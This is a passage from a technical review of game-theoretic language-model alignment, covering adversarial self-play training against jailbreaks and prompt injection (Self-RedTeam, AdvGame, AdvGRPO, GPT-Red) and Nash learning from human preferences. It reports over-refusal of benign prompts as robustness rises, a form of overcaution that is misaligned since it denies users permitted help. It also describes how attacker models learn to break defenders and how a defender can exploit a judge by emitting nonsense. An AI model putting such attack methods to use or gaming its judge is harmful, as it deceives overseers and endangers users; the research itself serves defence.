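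Payoffs can also be nearly opposite without rewarding the attacker for eliciting nonsense. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a score $A$ for how fully a response achieves the harmful objective. The attacker earns $A$ on harmful requests, plus a reward for well-formed prompts, and the defender earns $1-A$. A nonsense response has $A = 0$, so the attacker gains nothing from it. However, the defender can now exploit nonsense, because it earns as much as a careful refusal. A separate helpfulness reward on benign requests and a rule against switching languages to evade the judge make this harder. The method is called AdvGRPO because it trains both models with group relative policy optimisation.

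The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of benign prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model complied with. All the defenders started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Source and model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues: original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
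| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: original | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 |

The two groups got quite different results for the same original model, so comparisons across the two halves of the table are unreliable. Within each half, both methods with separate models made the defender much more robust. In AdvGRPO, the larger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender refused more benign requests.

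AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ in their judges, training algorithms and use of separate models as well as in their payoffs, and no experiment in these papers changes the payoffs alone. AdvGame's better results therefore don't show that payoffs should differ from zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues tested a version of AdvGame closer to Self-RedTeam. It kept AdvGame's payoffs and separate models but used single-response scores and group relative policy optimisation. Its attack success rates were 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN. The HarmBench rate is only slightly better than Self-RedTeam's.

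The trade-off between robustness and compliance was worse for the Llama model. AdvGame reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench from 25% to 7%, but the model's compliance with benign prompts that look like jailbreaks fell from 99% to 70%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop in compliance to a weaker attacker, which couldn't write enough difficult benign prompts for the defender to learn from. They measured a similar 73% for Self-RedTeam on the same Llama model, while Liu, Jiang and colleagues had reported 94%, so estimates of over-refusal depend heavily on the training run and the judge. General ability was better preserved, and AdvGame raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 34% to 41%.

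The attacker's KL penalty also limits what the defender learns, because it keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary readable text. When Paulus and colleagues attacked the trained Qwen model with two automated methods that write readable prompts, the attacks succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49% for the original model. For a method that doesn't need readable text, success fell from 62% to 25%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23%. As in the general regularised game, protection is weakest where the adversary's reference distribution puts little probability.

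### Self-play at the scale of a production model

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run of this kind, which OpenAI carried out with roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working on a task. The attacker may edit only a designated part of that material. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, which receives no reward if it breaks the rules.

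The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and completing its original task, so ignoring all outside material is a poor strategy. The attacker's and defender's payoffs are usually asymmetric, but they are often exactly opposite in simpler tests, where a program can check whether the model broke a specific instruction. Wallace and colleagues choose the payoff for each environment and don't derive a saddle-point guarantee.

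A smaller controlled experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender on held-out tests. This agrees with the AdvGame result that a learning attacker helps in practice, even though in theory it leaves the ideal defender unchanged.

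OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the training generalised, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half, along with entire datasets and the domain of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out group and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen steadily over successive models. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition except one, which the researchers found the grader had marked wrongly.

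GPT-5.6 was not GPT-Red's opponent in self-play, so even an exact equilibrium of that game would guarantee nothing about GPT-5.6. The 4% figure measures the model's performance against one strong attacker that had already supplied part of its training data. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries, and that GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content.

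### Narrow attackers and forgotten attacks

In all these projects, attackers tended to settle on a few strategies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%, because a defender that learns to resist a tactic makes it less effective. But self-play alone doesn't always prevent this. Wallace and colleagues' attacker still often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single learning defender.

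Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same collapse in AdvGRPO and tried two ways to keep the attacker's token choices more random. An adaptive entropy bonus increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other method stabilised token randomness but did not change the attacker's dominant strategy. The researchers suspect that the attacker's narrow range of strategies explains their defender's weaker results on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ in style from the attacker's.

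A simple calculation suggests why such remedies can fail. If each prompt $x$ uses one strategy $s$, the entropy of the prompts splits into two parts:

$$H(x) = H(s) + H(x\mid s).$$

The entropy of an attacker's prompts combines variety of strategy with variety of wording within each strategy. An attacker with one strategy and 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while one with ten equally likely strategies and 50 equally likely wordings for each has 6.2. A bonus for total entropy therefore gives the first attacker a larger reward, although the defender would learn more from the second. Zheng and colleagues' measure of similarity in meaning is better suited to the game, but two prompts on different subjects can still use the same strategy.

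Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore propose rewarding strategies that differ from those in earlier attempts or in the same batch. They also suggest varying the attacker's instructions, adding jailbreaks from outside sources and training against several defenders, but they tested none of these ideas. Wallace and colleagues did train against several defenders. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which indicates that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. GPT-Red's full training used a range of defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models.

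A pool of defenders also guards against forgetting. A player that trains only against the latest opponent may lose skills that worked against earlier ones, and the two players can then cycle through the same strategies. The policy can forget in this way because it is a neural network, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. Exact updates for each prompt would prevent this. Wallace and colleagues checked for forgetting by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of one self-play run. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, including the old ones, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills. An attacker trained alone against one defender did worse on models it hadn't trained against.

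The remedies for the defender keep older or simpler prompts in the training data. Self-RedTeam leaves half of its seed requests unaltered, so the defender still trains on plain requests alongside the attacker's latest versions. AdvGame's moving average makes both players change more slowly. Paulus and colleagues compare AdvGame with an earlier method that retrains the defender from scratch after each round of attacks. Attacks on that defender succeeded less than 2% of the time on every test, but it complied with only 11% of benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 70% for AdvGame, and scored 4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 41%.

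## When the adversary is a rival policy

When an attacker changes the prompts, a reward model or classifier still has to score the answers. If the adversary is instead a second policy answering the same prompt, the payoff can be the probability that people prefer the first policy's response, and no scores are needed. Munos and colleagues call this approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea at about the same time in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called the solution a minimax winner, a term from voting theory.

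### The preference game

Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be its average when $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from the rival. The game is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\; J(\pi,\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A preference model supplies $P$. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then training it on human comparisons.

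Maximizing the win rate and maximizing the average reward are different aims, even when a reward function explains every choice people make. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 0, while another gives a response with reward −2 70% of the time and one with reward 10 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.6, but people prefer the first policy's response 62% of the time. If the policy can choose any response, the two aims agree, because always giving the highest-reward response is optimal for both. They can favor different policies when a KL penalty or the network's limits restrict the choice.

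### Why the policy wins at least half the time

Every comparison has one winner, so $P(\pi\succ\pi') = 1 - P(\pi'\succ\pi)$. Swapping the players also swaps their penalties, which gives $J(\pi,\pi') = 1 - J(\pi',\pi)$. If the max-min of the game is $V$, the min-max is therefore $1-V$. The two are equal by the minimax theorem, so $V = 1/2$.

Swapping the two players' policies at any saddle point also gives a saddle point. For $\tau > 0$ there is only one saddle point, so both players must use the same policy $\pi^*$, and a developer needs only one model. Swamy and colleagues therefore sample several responses from one policy, compare them in pairs, and set each response's reward to the share of its comparisons that it wins.

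Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, state the guarantee as $J(\pi^*,\pi') \ge 1/2$ for every rival. Because $J$ includes the penalties, this does not bound the win rate directly. Moving the penalties to the other side gives the earlier bound, that the win rate is at least one half plus $\tau$ times the amount by which the policy's divergence from the reference exceeds the rival's. The reference policy has zero divergence, so the policy beats it more than half the time, and at least 70% of the time if $\tau = 0.1$ and the policy's divergence is 2. The policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time against rivals that move further from the reference than it does only if there are no penalties. The argument also requires both players' penalties to have the same weight. If $\tau \ne \tau'$, swapping the players changes the game, so the value need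 not be 1/2 and one model can no longer play both sides.

The KL penalty limits the policy more tightly in this game than in ordinary RLHF. At the saddle point, $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}$. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, or about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. This bound holds even in the worst case, when a faulty preference model predicts that a bad response always wins. Ordinary RLHF has no such bound because a reward model's scores can be wrong by any amount.

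The one-half win rate is an average over people, so it guarantees minorities little. If 60% of people always prefer one answer and 40% always prefer another, then without a penalty the equilibrium policy always gives the majority's answer. Brodkey and colleagues note that the welfare guarantee of Nash learning also holds only for the population as a whole, not for groups within it.

### A cycle among three responses

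Munos and colleagues illustrate the game with three responses, here called A, B and C, and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. Each type is indifferent on the other two pairs and chooses at random. With equal numbers of each type, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. The population's preferences therefore form a cycle even though no individual's strict preferences do.

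Suppose type 1 makes up a share $1/3-\varepsilon$ of the population and each other type $1/3+\varepsilon/2$. B's margin over A, meaning its win probability minus one half, is then $1/6-\varepsilon/2$, and the other two margins are $1/6+\varepsilon/4$. At equilibrium without penalties, a rival that always gives one response must win half the time. Against A, for example, what the policy gains by answering with B must cancel what it loses by answering with C. The three conditions make each response's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. A and B therefore each have probability $1/3+\varepsilon/2$, and C has $1/3-\varepsilon$.

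A reward model has to rank the three responses. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward is highest for the response with the highest average win rate, which is A when $\varepsilon$ is positive and B when $\varepsilon$ is negative.

| Share of type 1 | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Reward maximiser | Best rival's win rate against the reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | 35.3%, 35.3%, 29.3% | always A | 65% (always B) |
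| 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | any mixture | depends on the mixture |
| 37.3% | 31.3%, 31.3%, 37.3% | always B | 66% (always C) |

A small change in the population moves the equilibrium slightly but makes the reward maximiser switch from one response to another. Swamy and colleagues make the same objection to reward models. When two options are nearly tied, noise in the training data determines which one the policy always chooses.

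The jump occurs only because the KL penalty was left out. In the first row, the fitted rewards are about 0.04, −0.04 and 0. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$, ordinary RLHF gives the responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%, which change continuously with the population. At $\tau = 0.01$ the policy gives A 98% of the time, so the change is still continuous but very steep. The regularised equilibrium stays close to even at both values of $\tau$, with probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 36%, 35% and 29% at $\tau = 0.01$.

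The reward model's ranking also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards rank C first. If they compare only A with B and A with C, B ranks first. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model avoids this problem because it estimates each pair separately. That holds with unlimited data on every pair. But if nobody has compared A with C, a preference model also has to predict the result from other comparisons, and they provide no sound basis for the prediction when preferences form a cycle.

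### Pessimism about preferences

A policy can exploit errors in a preference model just as it exploits errors in a reward model. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues let the adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference model. The adversary may choose any preference model in a given class whose predictions on the recorded comparisons are close to the best-fitting model's. With $n$ comparisons, the trained policy falls short of the value of the game by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible rival.

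That is a stricter condition than in the reward game, where the data needed to cover only the policy the developer wanted to compete with. Ye and colleagues expect $C$ to be enormous in practice. They measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma chat models, one of which was trained on the other's responses.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that this kind of pessimism can also lead to bad choices when the data have gaps. Suppose people have compared A and B many times and A wins 90%, but nobody has compared either with C. If preferences need not be transitive, A's wins over B don't show how A would do against C. If the policy always answers A, the adversary can therefore answer C and assume that C always wins, which gives the policy a payoff of 0. If the policy always answers C, the adversary can answer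 A and assume that A always wins. The highest payoff the policy can guarantee is 1/4, which it achieves by answering C half the time, even though nobody has evaluated C.

Gupta and colleagues restrict the rival to responses that could have appeared in the preference data. In the example, the rival can no longer answer C, so the policy always answers A and wins at least half the time. They prove that the learned policy is preferable to any competitor under the same restriction.

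Their practical method, P3O, trains the policy against a preference model that adapts to the policy's current responses. They also tested PRPO, a simpler version that uses a reward model. On summarisation and helpful-assistant tasks, with a Gemini model as judge, both versions kept their quality as training continued. DPO and an ordinary policy-gradient method either overoptimised or needed such a strong KL penalty that they improved less. A Nash method without pessimism levelled off lower on summarisation. On the assistant task it matched the pessimistic methods' win rate, but its answers were much longer and more idiosyncratic. Since the reward-based version also did well, the benefit seems to come more from the pessimism than from dropping the reward.

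### An adversary that bends the preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, give the adversary a budget for changing the preference probabilities. Let $\hat P_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The game becomes

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,\min_{P}\; J(\pi,\pi';P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j}\mathrm{KL}(P_{ij}\,\|\,\hat P_{ij}) \le \rho,$$

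where each KL term compares two yes-or-no outcomes with the given probabilities. The adversary can spend the whole budget on one pair or spread it over many. Reversing a narrow majority is cheap, and Ahmed and colleagues call a policy that depends on such majorities a case of fragile consensus.

Suppose A beats B with an estimated probability of 0.52, and $\rho = 0.029$. The adversary can then choose any probability between 0.40 and 0.64. If we ignore the penalties, the standard equilibrium always answers A, and its win rate can fall to 40%. The robust policy answers A 58% of the time and wins at least 44%. This guarantee is below one half because only the adversary controls the preferences.

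This asymmetry means that one model can no longer play both sides. More seriously, the payoff multiplies the rival's probabilities by the preference probabilities. It is convex in each of them separately but not in both together, so the minimax theorem no longer applies. Solving for the best rival first still leaves the adversary minimising a concave function of the preferences. This type of problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

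Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace the hard budget with a price $\gamma$ for changing the preferences:

$$F(\pi,\gamma,\pi',P) = J(\pi,\pi';P) + \gamma\Big(\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{KL}(P_{ij}\|\hat P_{ij}) - \rho\Big).$$

In the substitute game, the policy and the multiplier $\gamma$ maximise $F$, while the rival and the preferences minimise it. If $\gamma$ can't fall below some $\gamma_{\min}$ with $\tau\gamma_{\min} \ge 1/4$, the two KL terms add enough curvature to the payoff to outweigh the problematic product term. The game is then an ordinary max-min game between two teams of two players, and it has a saddle point.

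When probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the substitute is never above the robust value and at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ below it. Letting probabilities range from 0 to 1 adds at most $\delta$ to the error. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, the average policy after $T$ steps has a robust value within $O(1/\sqrt T) + \rho\gamma_{\min}$ of the best. A further condition on the optimal multiplier removes the $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ term.

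These bounds can be very loose. Since $\gamma_{\min}$ is at least $1/(4\tau)$, the approximation error may be as large as $\rho/(4\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.2$ this is 1, the full range of a win probability. A small $\tau$ also slows convergence, because the worst-case constant contains $\tau e^{1/\tau}$ divided by the reference policy's smallest probability. At $\tau = 0.05$ the numerator alone is about 24 million.

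Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees, but the experiments do test whether training against changed preferences is useful. The smallest has 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The preferences among the three responses form a cycle with one narrow margin and two wide ones, and reversing the preference with the narrow margin makes a single response beat both others. Ahmed and colleagues used $\tau = 0.05$ for this test and solved the adversary's problem exactly. At $\rho = 0.2$, the standard equilibrium's worst-case value was 0.032 below the best possible, and the robust policy's was 0.001 below.

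The robust policy had a better worst case than the standard policy on all 60 prompts when the training and test budgets matched. When the training budget was too large, the robust policy could do worse than the standard one. With a training budget of 0.4 and a test budget of 0.05, it was worse on every prompt. Overestimating the uncertainty also hurts performance with reweighted comparisons.

In a larger test, the policies chose among eight continuations of an IMDb film review for each of 8,000 prompts. Of three simulated groups of annotators, one preferred detail, one brevity and one balance. The researchers varied the groups' shares at random. The robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the standard one in at least 77% of these mixes for every combination of training and test budget, and in 99% for the best combination.

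The count includes ties and doesn't measure the size of the wins. The test used a weight of $\tau = 0.01$. At that weight, if the reference is uniform, the one-half guarantee implies that no policy can win more than about 52% of the time against the exact standard equilibrium at the original mix. Many of the wins near that mix may therefore be very small.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, using a sampled version of the algorithm. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with those of the standard Nash method on 1,000 prompts.

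| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust model won clearly in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. This is better evidence than the IMDb count because the judges' preferences differed from the training preferences. But no budget was best for every judge, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to use.

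Horwitz and colleagues keep a rival policy as the adversary but protect against bad outcomes by applying a risk measure to the rival's responses. A response that narrowly beats every rival response can then score higher than one that easily beats most but always loses to a few. They prove that both players still share one equilibrium policy, so a single model can train against itself. That policy generally differs from the ordinary saddle point, so it loses the guarantee of an average win rate of at least one-half. In their experiments, safety improved and the overall win rate did not fall significantly.

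### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Without penalties, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which is the outcome of a voting rule that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Voters compare candidates in pairs, and the rule returns the lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that this property makes the rule suitable for language models.

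If one response, the Condorcet winner, beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. Otherwise the lottery mixes responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists further properties, including that adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the others' chances. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. In the three-type example with equal shares, adding a copy of C raises A's average win rate to 56%, above B's 44% and C's 50%, so a reward maximiser would always choose A. The lottery still gives A and B a third each and divides the last third between the copies of C.

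Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much of this depends on using the win probability as the payoff. They replace $P$ with a function $\Psi(P)$ and show that the game always selects the Condorcet winner exactly when

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

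The preference model can therefore be badly calibrated, as long as it correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every comparison. It is most likely to get this wrong when the majority is narrow, and Robust Nash Alignment addresses this weakness.

A payoff that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ to keep the policy within the Smith set. Some preference models in use break this condition because their output depends on the order of the two responses. Averaging the predictions for both orders would restore it.

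These results concern games without penalties. With a KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, even one that loses to every other response.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Because comparisons don't show how much people care, the equilibrium policy can choose the answer with the lower average value. Suppose 30% of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0, while the rest value them at 0 and 0.25. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model in which a difference of 1 gives a 98% chance of choosing the better answer, the second answer wins 52% of comparisons. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives the second answer, which has an average value of 0.175, compared with 0.30 for the first.

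Gölz and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the value a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Let values lie between 0 and 1, and let a person prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ gives that person's values and a larger $b$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

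$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

for some population, however many people take part. At $b = 4$, the figure in the example, this is 2.07. More consistent choices make the bound worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $b/2$ | about $b/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | at least exponential in $b$, or unbounded |

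For large $b$, Nash learning matches the lower bound for any reference policy and any choice of pairs to compare. RLHF's distortion is at least twice as large, and it has no upper limit when the two responses in each comparison depend on each other. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF without a KL limit amounts to the Borda rule, which ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, so its result depends on which responses each one is compared with. These distortions are worst cases over populations, and the two methods may do equally well for a typical one. In the two-answer example they choose the same answer.

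### Matching the spread of preferences

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a developer may want the policy to give each about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$ does this, and Shi and colleagues call it preference matching. Nash learning without a penalty does not, because a Bradley-Terry population with no ties always has a Condorcet winner, and the learned policy always gives that response.

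They prove that changing the payoff can't fix this if every response has the same payoff against itself and the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Under these assumptions, no payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. If the payoff may also depend on the number of possible responses $n$, a solution exists, with payoff $-\pi_j/\pi_i$ between different responses and $n-1$ for a response against itself. For a language model, however, $n$ is extremely large and unknown.

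The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, and including it changes the answer. If the payoff is the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, it equals $r(y)-r(y')$ under the Bradley-Terry model, so the game splits into two separate RLHF problems, as Ye and colleagues also point out. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 1$, the solution of each is exactly $\pi(y)\propto e^{r(y)}$. With a real reference model, the solution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, which combines people's preferences with the reference model's own probabilities. The penalty and the reward can therefore produce preference matching without any contribution from the rival policy.

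### The case for scalar rewards

The main argument against rewards is that they can't represent cyclic preferences, so its strength depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when at least three people rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But people don't rank responses at random. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the preference model from their summarisation test on real outputs, only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The closest Bradley-Terry model differed from the preference model's predictions by about 3 percentage points on average. These results come from one automated judge on one task, and the preferences of human populations with sharper disagreements could be more cyclic.

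Preference models are not much more accurate either, except in one area. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench.

| Base model and type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, reward | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B, preference | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, reward | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
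| Llama 3 8B, preference | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The roughly 7-point gain in reasoning probably has little to do with preference cycles, since a correct proof should beat any wrong one. Reading two solutions side by side may simply make errors easier to spot.

Using rewards also takes less computation. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the need to solve a min-max problem as the main drawback of Nash learning. Swamy and colleagues note that when a reward does explain people's choices, the minimax winner without penalties is the policy that maximises that reward, so the extra computation does not change the result.

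In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, with another language model as judge, the best Nash policy beat the RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons, while plain self-play won only 48.9%. A policy trained solely to beat the reference model did so 94% of the time but won just 15% against RLHF, so the choice of rival mattered more than the switch from rewards to preferences. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully, and the reward and preference models may have differed in quality. They present the experiment as showing that the approach can work, not that it is better than RLHF.

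## Algorithms that reach the saddle point

The formula for the equilibrium policy contains the policy itself, so a developer has to approximate it iteratively. The simplest method is self-play, which repeatedly shifts the policy towards responses that beat its current ones. When preferences form a cycle, self-play moves the policy away from the equilibrium.

### Why self-play spirals outwards

Suppose B always beats A, A always beats C and C always beats B, as in rock-paper-scissors. Without penalties, the equilibrium policy $u$ gives each response a third of the time. Self-play with multiplicative updates sets

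$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a form of mirror descent, because the new policy maximises its win rate against the old one minus $1/\eta$ times its KL divergence from the old one. With $\eta = 2$, the first three steps are:

| Step | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.070 |
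| 1 | 44.3% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 0.091 |
| 2 | 34.0% | 51.1% | 14.9% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 60.0% | 17.1% | 0.151 |

The policy moves from A to B because B beats A, and C then starts to grow because C beats B. The divergence rises at every step. Substituting the update into the definition of KL shows why:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(u\|\pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}\big] - \eta P(u\succ\pi_t).$$

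The uniform policy wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so the last term is $\eta/2$. By Jensen's inequality, the first term is at least $\eta$ times the policy's win rate against itself, which is also $\eta/2$. So the divergence never falls, and it rises whenever the policy uses all three responses and is not already at the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this increase but do not reverse it.

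*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods on a similar three-response cycle. Iterated DPO, iterated identity preference optimisation (IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error) and an unpenalised self-play method all cycled and moved away from the equilibrium.

### Why the average still converges

The first term in the equation also has an upper limit. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds it by $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Replacing $u$ with any rival $\pi'$, adding up $T$ steps and using the fact that a KL divergence can't be negative gives

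$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi'\succ\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the rival's win rate against the average policy, which answers using one of the $T$ past policies, chosen at random. With $N$ possible responses, a uniform initial policy and the best step size, no rival's win rate exceeds $\tfrac12 + \sqrt{\log N/(2T)}$. For three responses and 1,000 steps, the limit is 52.3%. The individual policies circle the equilibrium, and their errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

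To use this average with a language model, the developer would have to keep every copy of the model ready to answer. A thousand copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the networks' weights takes less memory but generally gives a different policy. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of weights in their summarisation experiment. The best version won 51% of comparisons with the RLHF policy, while their main method won 59.8%. Most later work therefore looks for algorithms whose last iterate converges.

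### How Nash-MD makes the last iterate converge

With a KL penalty in the game, the mirror-descent update becomes

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \eta P(y\succ\pi_t) + \text{constant}.$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the effect of earlier steps, which counteracts the outward drift. In the rock-paper-scissors game with a uniform reference and $\eta = 1$, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the policy's distance from it (in log-probabilities) by 1.04 without the penalty and by 0.945 with $\tau = 0.1$. At $\eta = 3$ the policy spirals outwards even with the penalty, so the penalty works only if the step size is small enough.

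Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), also changes the opponent. It first mixes the current policy geometrically with the reference, then takes a mirror-descent step from this mixture and against it:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

A short argument shows why this converges. Let $\pi^*$ be the equilibrium of the penalised game. From the definition of the mixture,

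$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \eta\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

By the same calculation as for the average policy, the second step changes the divergence by at most $-\eta\big(P(\pi^*\succ\tilde\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big)+\eta^2/8$. Adding the two together leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) - \eta\big[J(\pi^*,\tilde\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big] + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

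The bracket is never negative, because the equilibrium policy's penalised payoff is at least one half against every opponent. So each step shrinks the divergence by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ and adds a small error. If the opponent were $\pi_t$ instead of the mixture, the penalty terms would not combine into $J$.

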